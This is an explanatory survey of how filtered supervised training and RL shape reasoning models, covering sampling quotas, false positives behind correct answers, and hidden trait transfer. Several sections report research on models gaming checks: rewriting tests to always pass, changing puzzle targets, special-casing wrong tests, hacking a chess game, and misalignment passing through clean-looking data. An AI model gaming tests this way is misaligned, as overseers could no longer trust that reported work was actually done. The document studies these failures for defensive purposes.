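Filling quotas takes a lot of computation because most attempts at a hard problem fail. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples to fill their quotas for more than 95% of questions, which took about 160 days on a single A100 processor. They note that a slightly lower target would have required far less computation. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a less demanding schedule: two attempts at every problem, ten at those still unsolved, and a hundred at those that remain.

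Developers can also rebalance the data without much new sampling. Guo and colleagues compared several ways to do this on one model, with eight samples per question. After five rounds, ordinary filtering had raised the model's average score from 31.2 to 41.0. Capping each question at four outputs gave 41.8, making extra attempts at the questions with more failures gave 42.5, and repeating the scarce outputs until every question appeared equally often gave 42.8. Since repetition adds no new solutions, much of the benefit must have come from the balance. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives another option, which is to keep a single output per prompt.

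When a model first trains on its own accepted outputs without a quota, the training in effect raises its average pass rate, so going from 1% to 2% on one problem counts a fiftieth as much as going from 50% to 100% on another. Huang and colleagues show that giving every prompt equal weight, as a quota does, instead raises the average logarithm of the pass rate, so the two improvements count equally. But within each prompt, the accepted outputs keep the relative probabilities the teacher gave them, and on a hard problem a larger share of them may be lucky guesses.

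### Filtered training and RL on the same prompts

Chaudhry's comparison of filtered SFT with GRPO shows how these effects combine. Each problem applies a chain of operations to a range of whole numbers, for example keeping the even ones, squaring them and reporting the median. Chaudhry classed a problem as easy if Qwen3-4B-Base solved it in at least six of eight attempts, and hard if it solved it in one or none.

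The main comparison used the 73 prompts from a mixed set of 100 that the base model solved at least once but not every time. For the supervised method, Chaudhry drew 192 outputs per prompt from the base model, removed wrong answers and exact duplicates, and trained on the rest. GRPO sampled from the current model at each of its 300 steps.

| Model | Accuracy with the most probable tokens | Average accuracy of random samples | Pass@64 |
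|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Filtered SFT, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Filtered SFT, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

The first two columns cover 300 held-out problems. Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled outputs is correct, covers the first 100 of them.

GRPO led SFT by 10.9 points on the main measure. It had more samples in this comparison, 19,200 against 14,016, but its lead was similar on the two prompt sets where both had the same number of samples. GRPO answers were also longer and were cut off at the length limit more often. GRPO's lead on the curated prompts would still be 7.8 points if every cut-off SFT answer counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong.

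Filtered SFT raised the accuracy of random samples, but the gain may have little to do with counting. In a control run, Chaudhry used GRPO to reward the model for finishing with a clearly stated answer, whether or not it was correct. Average accuracy rose to 60.3%, higher than any version of filtered SFT achieved.

Most of GRPO's improvement on the curated and mixed prompts came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, the one-round SFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. The kept samples' tilt towards easy problems probably explains part of the gap between SFT and GRPO. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples, or 7.5%. Chaudhry set no quota and acknowledges that one might have narrowed the gap.

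Filtered SFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated prompts than when trained on the full mixed set. Before the experiment, Chaudhry had predicted that training on the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, because they are the ones GRPO can learn from. Curation determines which prompts enter the dataset, but within the curated set, prompts with higher pass rates still contributed more examples.

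Three rounds of resampling closed 3.2 points of the gap. This is weak evidence, since running the same model on a different machine could shift its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points reflect several differences at once: GRPO trains on failures, compares outputs within a group, refreshes its samples 300 times instead of three, uses a higher learning rate and draws more samples.

Pass@64 barely changed, and none of the trained models scored higher on it than the base model. This fits Brun and Sun's result that filtering only redistributes probability among behaviours the model already has. Like filtering, GRPO made the model more reliable on this task at problems it could already solve occasionally.

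Chaudhry's experiment kept outputs from the base model, so it does not measure the effect of a final supervised stage after reinforcement learning. With an RL-trained teacher, most of the improvement would come from the difference between the teacher and the base model, and filtering would contribute less. To test that, Chaudhry would have to sample from the finished GRPO model, filter its outputs and train the base model on them.

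### What the discarded failures contain

The mathematics leaves it unclear whether GRPO's use of failures explains its lead. Russo proves that the first training step on a model's own accepted outputs points, on average, in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic RL algorithm. REINFORCE also gives failures no weight when success scores 1 and failure scores 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which gives failures weight, but Huang and colleagues say the main benefit of such adjustments is a less noisy estimate of the direction.

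The two methods differ after that first step. RL samples new outputs from the updated model, including any mistakes it now makes, while SFT continues with the stored dataset. The single round on Chaudhry's curated prompts took 1,664 steps on outputs generated before the model was updated, so the data could not reveal any errors the model had learned during the round.

Other experiments suggest that using fresh samples matters at least as much as including failures. Xiong and colleagues (2025), cited by Chaudhry, trained only on successes but drew new samples at every iteration, and came close to GRPO. Zhu and colleagues (2025), also cited by Chaudhry, found that penalising failures without rewarding successes often matched GRPO. Training on either successes or failures alone may be enough for most of the gain if the samples come from the current model.

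Failures contain information that successes lack. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that on some problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, which points to a specific mistake. On harder problems, the wrong answers were generally more varied. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers in both cases, and if a problem has no correct outputs, it does not appear in the dataset at all.

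By the final supervised stage, the teacher has already trained on its failures during RL. The student usually starts from the base model, which has not, and trains on the teacher's correct solutions without any examples of the errors the base model tends to make. It trains on its own mistakes only if developers add another RL run, as DeepSeek did for R1.

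## Outputs that pass the check and are still wrong

The argument for the final supervised stage depends on the accepted outputs being right, but most checkers test only part of what makes an output right. A model can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, as when two mistakes in working out 17 × 6 cancel and the trace still ends in 102. In programming, a model can also make the tests pass without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests. Its reasoning may then be clear throughout, including the step where it decides to cheat. The checker accepts both kinds of false positive, so the student trains on every token of them.

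### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because a model can pass the check by guessing. Suppose every question has four options, and a model knows the answer to 20% of the questions and picks at random on the rest. It gets 20% right through knowledge and another 20% (a quarter of the remaining 80%) through luck, so half of its correct outputs are lucky guesses. Each guess comes with a trace that argues for the chosen option, and a checker that only matches answers doesn't distinguish that trace from one based on knowledge.

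Drawing more samples per question makes it more likely that a guess is accepted. On a question the model cannot do at all, each sample has a 75% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all 16 are wrong is $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%. The developer therefore has a 99% chance of accepting at least one output, and accepts four on average, which is enough to fill a quota of four outputs per question with guesses. Adding more answer options helps only somewhat. With eight options, a third of the same model's correct outputs would be guesses, and 16 samples would still produce an accepted output 88% of the time. Preferring questions on which the samples agree, as Tencent does, is a better defence, because random guesses are spread across the options.

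According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, all 22,000 science questions in R1's RL data were multiple-choice, with four to eight options, and so were the logic puzzles that DeepSeek collected from the web. The science questions alone made up more than a quarter of the reasoning prompts, and RL rewarded a lucky guess on them as much as an informed answer. Science makes up only about 1% of the samples in the final supervised dataset, and DeepSeek does not say how many of those are multiple-choice. Any larger effect of guessing would have come earlier, through the habits the teacher learned during RL.

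Some developers drop multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention both practices in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They study a task where neither is possible, in which a model critiques two responses and picks the better one. When the models picked correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and a specialised 7-billion-parameter model 44%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with open-ended answers, flawed reasoning behind a correct answer was extremely rare. The researchers graded each critique by its similarity to one written by a person, so they may have counted some sound critiques as flawed for raising different points. That could inflate the rates, but it probably doesn't explain the whole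 difference from mathematics.

### Flawed reasoning behind open-ended answers

Even on open-ended questions, where wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, a flawed trace may be more likely to end at the right answer than a random guess would be. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. In a separate test, they had the model answer competition problems without any working. The correct answer was among the model's top 64 candidates for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On one of the benchmarks, AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time.

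Mang and colleagues use the term "Miracle Step" for a trace that jumps to the correct expression with no valid derivation. In one example, the model tries two pairs of functions that fail, then produces the correct pair, tests it for $n = 1$ only, and states that it is the only solution. On problems with Miracle Steps, the correct answer was among the 64 candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for other false positives. The researchers suspect that the model's initial training included many of these problems and that it gives the memorized answer when its derivation fails. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. If they are right, well-known contest problems are risky prompts no matter how many wrong answers they allow.

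Four annotators sorted the trained model's false positives into six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing $x$ = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
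| Unproved assumptions | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Errors with no effect | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are worse to copy than others. A student model that learns to skip the check for zero will usually still get the right answer, but one that learns to cancel digits will almost always get new problems wrong.

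Published rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers range from almost zero to more than 80%, and much of the spread comes from how strictly researchers grade. The near-zero result on MATH-500 comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing each solution with a reference solution. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) used three language models to score every step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and counted a trace as flawed if its average fell below 0.8, so one wrong step in four is enough to fail. By this standard, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers from three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning, and one model reached 84% on questions that require combining several facts. In the paper's example, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, but still gets the correct answer, 12, because it also gets the multiplication wrong.

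Advani's figures are probably too high for judging training data. The average rate was slightly lower on multiple-choice science questions (51%) than on grade-school word problems with open-ended answers (55%), whereas guessing would make it higher on multiple-choice questions. The score must therefore reflect something other than luck, perhaps many small slips in otherwise sound solutions. Advani also suggests that one model had the highest rate because its longer traces gave it more chances to make an error.

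Human grading is more reliable but covers fewer problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions step by step, ignoring minor errors that did not affect the answer. For the maths-specialised model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, false positives made up a larger share of correct answers on harder benchmarks. On AIME problems, general-purpose models had higher false positive rates than mathematical ones, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model. Drawing more samples and choosing the best did not solve the problem. The researchers warn that false positives enter any supervised dataset filtered by final answer, and cite DART-Math as an example of such filtering. They did not test models that write long reasoning traces, which are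 the usual teachers in a final supervised stage.

Newer and stronger models make these errors too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model was a false positive. On those questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 had flawed reasoning. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary questions because of how the questions were picked.

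*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) reported reasoning errors in 3.4% of correct answers to grade-school problems, down from 14.0% for the previous best system. It found that rewarding final answers alone was enough to get the answers right, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback.

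This matters for the final supervised stage because its teacher is trained with RL that rewards only answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that such training lowered a small model's score for valid traces from 0.56 to 0.40. Another measure of its reasoning rose from 0.33 to 0.54, so the evidence is mixed. Rewarding only the individual steps led to an even lower validity score, 0.22, because the model wrote long chains that contradicted themselves. With a reward based 90% on steps and 10% on the answer, the validity score was 0.60.

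Hard problems are the most likely to produce such outputs. Mang and colleagues let their answer-trained model attempt each AIME 2024 problem up to 1,024 times. It reached the correct answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but it produced a correct answer whose reasoning also passed review on only 27%. For more than half of the problems it appeared to solve, every accepted output was a false positive. A developer who keeps sampling until each hard problem has its quota of correct answers would add these false positives to the dataset.

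### Checkers that read the reasoning

A developer can have a language model check the reasoning too, as DeepSeek did for part of R1's dataset. DeepSeek's instructions to the judge define an incorrect output as one with major errors in key steps or in the conclusion, and a correct output as one with no errors at all, so an output with one minor error fits neither definition. The instructions also require the reasoning to match the reference's, which could count against a valid solution that takes a different route.

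*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tests how well automated judges detect flawed reasoning, including process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The judges flagged between 69.5% and 93.8% of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of those that ended in a right one. They spotted circular reasoning 74% to 91% of the time, but missing reasoning, the main defect of a Miracle Step, only 18% to 49% of the time.

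They also accepted only 79.3% to 89.8% of the sound solutions. Suppose 1,000 outputs have correct answers, but 100 of them have flawed reasoning. A checker near the middle of both ranges, which accepts 85% of sound solutions and catches 55% of flawed ones, would keep 765 sound outputs and 45 flawed ones. The share of flawed outputs would fall from 10% to 5.6%, but the developer would lose 135 sound outputs to remove 55 flawed ones.

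A checker does better with criteria specific to each problem. Mang and colleagues compared three detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching false positives and avoiding false alarms. A process reward model scored 0.38, a small language model given a list of the six types scored 0.55, and a model trained to grade against a rubric written for the specific problem scored 0.69. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric-trained model gave full marks were false positives.

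These rubric scores also served as the reward in RL, which tackles the problem before any filtering. The resulting model produced 50 Miracle Steps, compared with 175 for the answer-trained model. Errors with no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the model wrote out its derivations in more detail. That tradeoff looks good for a developer building a supervised dataset.

Randomly rejecting some sound outputs does little harm, since the developer can draw more samples, but systematic rejections change what the student learns. A program that compares answers as text would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, and so discard many correct solutions from a model that usually writes decimals. To avoid this when preparing R1's warm-up data, DeepSeek compared mathematical expressions with SymPy, a symbolic algebra program. A mistake in the reference answer is worse, because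 the checker then rejects every correct output and accepts only those with the same mistake. The JT-SAFE-V2 team dropped questions for which none of the teacher's outputs passed the check, which removes many such errors but also questions that are merely too hard for the teacher.

### Cheats that pass the tests

A model that can edit files can pass a test without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures this exactly in a small environment. The model receives a few numbers and has to combine them, using each once, to reach a target. It gets one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns both. It can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. A separate check against the original puzzle, used only for evaluation,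 shows whether the model solved it.

They first ran RL directly on eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then added a supervised stage. They collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats. o4-mini had not been asked to cheat, but it occasionally rewrote the test when it could not find a solution.

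Right after fine-tuning on these traces, the models almost never cheated. Once RL began, several started to cheat within about 100 steps, although the Qwen3 models took longer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to cheat from RL alone, had cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Their ability to solve the puzzles honestly declined as they cheated more.

Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and those of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether resistant models had been trained on too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 traces in which cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20%, and trained three small models on them. Higher shares led to earlier cheating in all three. Llama-3.2-3B reached roughly 80% at every share. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19%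 and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both levelled off at between 45% and 52%.

The share of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after training on 100 cheats among 2,000 traces than after training on nearly 200 among 15,599. Honest traces may also offer some protection. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated about 60% of the time after RL with no supervised stage, compared with 19% after training on data that was 95% honest. But the experiment had no fixed-size dataset without cheats, so it cannot show how much of this protection came from the honest traces.

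The supervised data also appears to have determined how the models cheated. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried a few combinations, then replaced the test with one that always passes, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Nearly all its cheats took this form. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained only with RL, changed the target to 175, a number it had already reached, and all its cheats involved changing the target. The models also differ in size, so the supervised data may not explain the whole difference.

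The models cheated in other ways on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often wrote code that just returned the values in the visible tests. A monitoring model classed 38% of its passing solutions as cheats, up from 3% before any of this training.

The experiment is limited as evidence about training a model on its own outputs, because the teacher was a different model, o4-mini, and the damage appeared only after more RL. Further RL is common in practice, since DeepSeek and many others run it after the supervised stage. A model's own outputs could also easily contain more cheats than o4-mini's did, because RL against a flawed test rewards every cheat that works. Filtering then raises the share of cheats further, as it does with any habit that helps outputs pass.

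When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats before fine-tuning and repeated the same RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Instructions not to touch the test also suppressed cheating, but they reduced honest performance, to zero in the stricter version. Penalising cheats during RL worked better than these instructions and required only a program that detects edited files. Cheats are harder to recognise in real software projects, where editing a test is sometimes part of the job. Whether a student can pick up a teacher's tendency to cheat from outputs that contain no cheats is a separate question.

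### Does filtering for correctness matter?

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checking answers hardly matters when building reasoning datasets. The team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In most of them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples generated by a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They tried many ways of removing bad answers, including verification by a language model and agreement between samples, but none produced a significant improvement. Choosing good questions and drawing many answers to each did help. An appendix suggests that verification may hurt a 7-billion-parameter student but help one with 32 billion.

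Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), cited by Khalifa and colleagues, offer an explanation in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations: Structure, Not Content, Is What Matters!* They found that a model trained on long traces with wrong answers scored only 3.2% lower than one trained on correct traces. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered scores far more. On this view, the student mainly learns how to structure long reasoning, when to check it and when to try another approach, and a trace that ends in the wrong answer can demonstrate all of this.

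Filtering can also remove useful examples. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a paper on a model that reasons about images and text, reports that filtering examples by difficulty or length lowered performance, and attributes this to a loss of variety in the answers. These filters did not test correctness, but a correctness filter also removes most examples of hard problems. If the added errors do little harm, it may be worth keeping them to cover more of these problems.

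The results in *daVinci-Agency*, where GLM-4.6 scored about twice as high after training on its own filtered attempts as on unfiltered ones, point the other way. The training tasks were chains of real changes to software projects, and the effect varied widely by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing software issues) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
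| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Training on unfiltered attempts nearly eliminated the model's ability to fix software. Filtering prevented this loss but brought little other improvement. Excluding SciCode, the average score fell slightly, from 0.491 before fine-tuning to 0.485 after filtered training.

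In this experiment, GLM-4.6 itself compared each patch with the one that human developers had written, and kept patches that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The agent also had up to three chances to revise a failed patch using GLM-4.6's comments, so some of the benefit may come from better attempts instead of stricter selection.

Several differences could explain why these results disagree, although no experiment here varies them one at a time. One is how much each student had to learn. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was learning to write long reasoning traces by training on those of a much stronger model, so it could learn something even from a failed trace. GLM-4.6 trained on its own attempts, which demonstrated a way of working it already had, so it had little to learn from a failed attempt except the mistakes in it.

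Failures also vary in how much of the attempt is wrong. A math trace with a wrong answer may consist mostly of valid steps and one mistake. In *daVinci-Agency*, the agent's code from one stage carried over into the next, so an early mistake could ruin all the later work that depended on it. Successful attempts averaged 116 tool calls, and a failed one could contain dozens of actions that developers wouldn't want a model to copy.

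The proportion of failures probably also matters. If a teacher answers 90% of questions correctly, filtering removes only a tenth of the dataset. *daVinci-Agency* limited its chains to five changes because the agent succeeded too rarely on longer ones, which suggests that its unfiltered data contained many failures.

A final supervised stage like DeepSeek-R1's falls between the two cases. The teacher and student share a base model, as in self-training, but the student restarts from that base and has to learn long reasoning from scratch, like the student in *OpenThoughts*. In mathematics, where an RL-trained teacher is usually right, training on an occasional wrong answer may do little harm. Skipping the filter would be much riskier for long agent tasks.

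The usual way of comparing datasets can miss cheats. Guha and colleagues measured their student models' performance after SFT, without any RL afterward. Khalifa and colleagues' contaminated dataset would have looked harmless in that kind of test, because the models trained on it hardly cheated until RL began.

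## Habits that survive in outputs with nothing wrong in them

The argument's second premise is that a student trained on correct outputs learns only what makes them correct. Testing this requires a dataset free of mistakes and cheats. The Countdown-Code experiment gives the premise some support, because a model hardly cheated once the researchers removed the cheats from its training data. Other experiments count against it, including one in which training on honest solutions made a model cheat more.

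### Honest code from a model told to pass the tests

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems with a few test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the wrong answer the test expects for that one input. They instructed the model in a system prompt, which comes before the user's request, to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, or it would not be rewarded. With this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time.

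The researchers drew ten outputs per problem, used a language model to identify the cheats, and kept one honest solution at random. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt included, and separately with it deleted, so that the same honest solution appeared as the response to the problem alone.

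On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the system prompt cheated less than the original GPT-4o-mini. The model trained without it cheated significantly more than the original, and nearly as much as a model trained only on cheats with the system prompt left in. That last comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because a model trained on cheats alongside an instruction to cheat may learn to cheat only when told to. The model trained only on cheats with the prompt removed cheated the most.

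The likely explanation is in the reasoning traces. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one kept example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gives 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model writes that the test seems incorrect and that it could add a condition to get around it, then decides to start with the correct logic and submits a single correct line of code. A checker that looks only at the code would find nothing wrong, but the student also trains on the passage about getting around the test.

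Training on honest examples could increase cheating. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a model's reasoning mentions getting around the tests in 10% of its outputs, and that the model cheats in half of those, or 5% of all outputs. Training on honest traces might raise the share of outputs that mention it to 30% and lower the fraction of those that cheat to a third. The overall cheating rate would then double to 10%, even though the model cheated less often when its reasoning mentioned the idea. If the reasoning had already mentioned it in 90% of outputs, that share could rise only slightly, and the same training would cut the cheating rate from 45% to about 30%.

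Results on other models fit this pattern. The researchers trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, with the system prompt deleted. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before the training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

The filter may also have changed the mix of problems, but this probably explains little of the effect. If it had removed the problems on which the model cheats most often, the remaining traces would mostly discuss cheating on problems where it was hard to do. But with ten attempts per problem, even a problem on which the model cheats 80% of the time has an 89% chance of supplying at least one honest solution.

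The researchers agreed that training a model on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be an informative control, but they did not do it. If cheating still rose, the tendency would have to come from the code. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they are almost certain that the mechanism does not explain why deployed frontier models cheat.

Developers don't normally tell a model to special-case tests when they build a final dataset. But RL against flawed tests could influence the teacher in a similar way, and it might then write about the tests more often than the base model would. A perfect filter would remove the outputs that cheat, but it wouldn't change how likely the teacher is to produce one honest output relative to another.

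Developers usually train the student from the base model, which has had no such RL and probably cheats little. Judging by the invented numbers, honest traces do the most harm to a model like that. Even so, the student might cheat less than the RL checkpoint the developer would otherwise release.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up habits from outputs that never mention them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, by prompting or fine-tuning it. This teacher then generated outputs unrelated to the trait, which in the main experiment were only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning.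 Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait served as controls.

The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the training data was code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. One version closely resembles rejection sampling. The teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code and had become broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful responses to ordinary open-ended questions. The researchers kept only the reasoning traces that reached correct answers and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Neither language-model classifiers nor manual inspection reliably detected the traits in the data.

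The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the claim to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

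Later work extended the effect from preferences to skills and cheating. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the researchers trained only certain parts of both models. Training on the original model's answers brought no improvement. A final supervised stage might therefore pass on some of the teacher's useful abilities in the same way.

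Dubiński and colleagues studied cheating in a chess environment where a model can beat a strong opponent only by hacking the game. They altered a teacher's internal activations so that it nearly always tried to hack, then trained students on 100,000 number sequences it generated. The students hacked in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the controls. They trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which provide more information than kept outputs do. In another experiment, a student that saw only the sampled numbers needed a dataset 50 times larger to learn a hidden rule, and still learned it less well.

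### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the subject of the outputs, if both models started from the same parameters. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and $\Delta_S$ the student's first update as it learns to match the teacher's outputs. For a squared-error loss and small changes, the core of the argument is:

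$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \alpha\,\lVert J\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $J$ measures how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A square cannot be negative, so the student's update never points away from the teacher's. It has a positive component in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change left these outputs unaffected.

A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why this works. The model outputs the number $a + b$, and $b$ alone determines how much it likes owls. Both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises $b$ to 1, which also raises its output from 0 to 1. A student that starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained to output 1 raises them equally, to 0.5. It ends up liking owls half as much as the teacher does, although it was trained only on the number.

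Suppose the student comes from a different base model, whose number is $a - b$. To output 1, the student raises $a$ to 0.5 and lowers $b$ to −0.5, so it learns to dislike owls. The teacher's number carries information about owls only for a student that connects the number to owls in the same way as the teacher.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the student's first update, not the thousands that follow. A larger change in the teacher makes its outputs more distinctive, but can also reduce the fraction of that change that the student recovers. The theorem also assumes that the student imitates whatever the teacher outputs, whereas a correctness filter selects among the outputs. This difference matters little when nearly all of the teacher's outputs pass the filter.

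### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. In their experiments, preferences transferred best with add-ons of intermediate size and not at all when they trained every parameter.

The transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. If these results hold generally, a developer who updates every parameter and serves the model under varied prompts is less likely to see this transfer.

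Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions both to this claim and to the shared-origin condition. They transferred preferences between models with 160 million parameters while training every parameter. They also varied what teacher and student had in common, and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control:

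| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also found that part of the preference is transmitted through how often the teacher uses each number. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models. Only 5% to 36% remained in the larger OLMo models, so frequencies may matter less as models grow.

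### Correct answers from teachers with different dispositions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used ordinary science and reasoning questions instead of number sequences, which are an artificial kind of training data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of its objective, and another to avoid them. The training barely changed the copies' scores on knowledge tests. These two teachers then answered the same questions. The researchers kept only correct responses, and only to questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. They then trained each smaller model on responses from one of the two teachers.

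To measure the result, they put each student in charge of an operation and had it choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. These students came from different base models than the teachers, yet they took on their teachers' dispositions. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided harm:

| Student | Tokens left out of training | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
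|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3 | 36.8 | 9.5 |

Divergence tokens are the tokens in a response where the other teacher would have chosen a different one. They made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the loss narrowed the gap considerably, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not. But finding them requires a second teacher with a contrasting disposition, so a developer has to know which disposition to look for.

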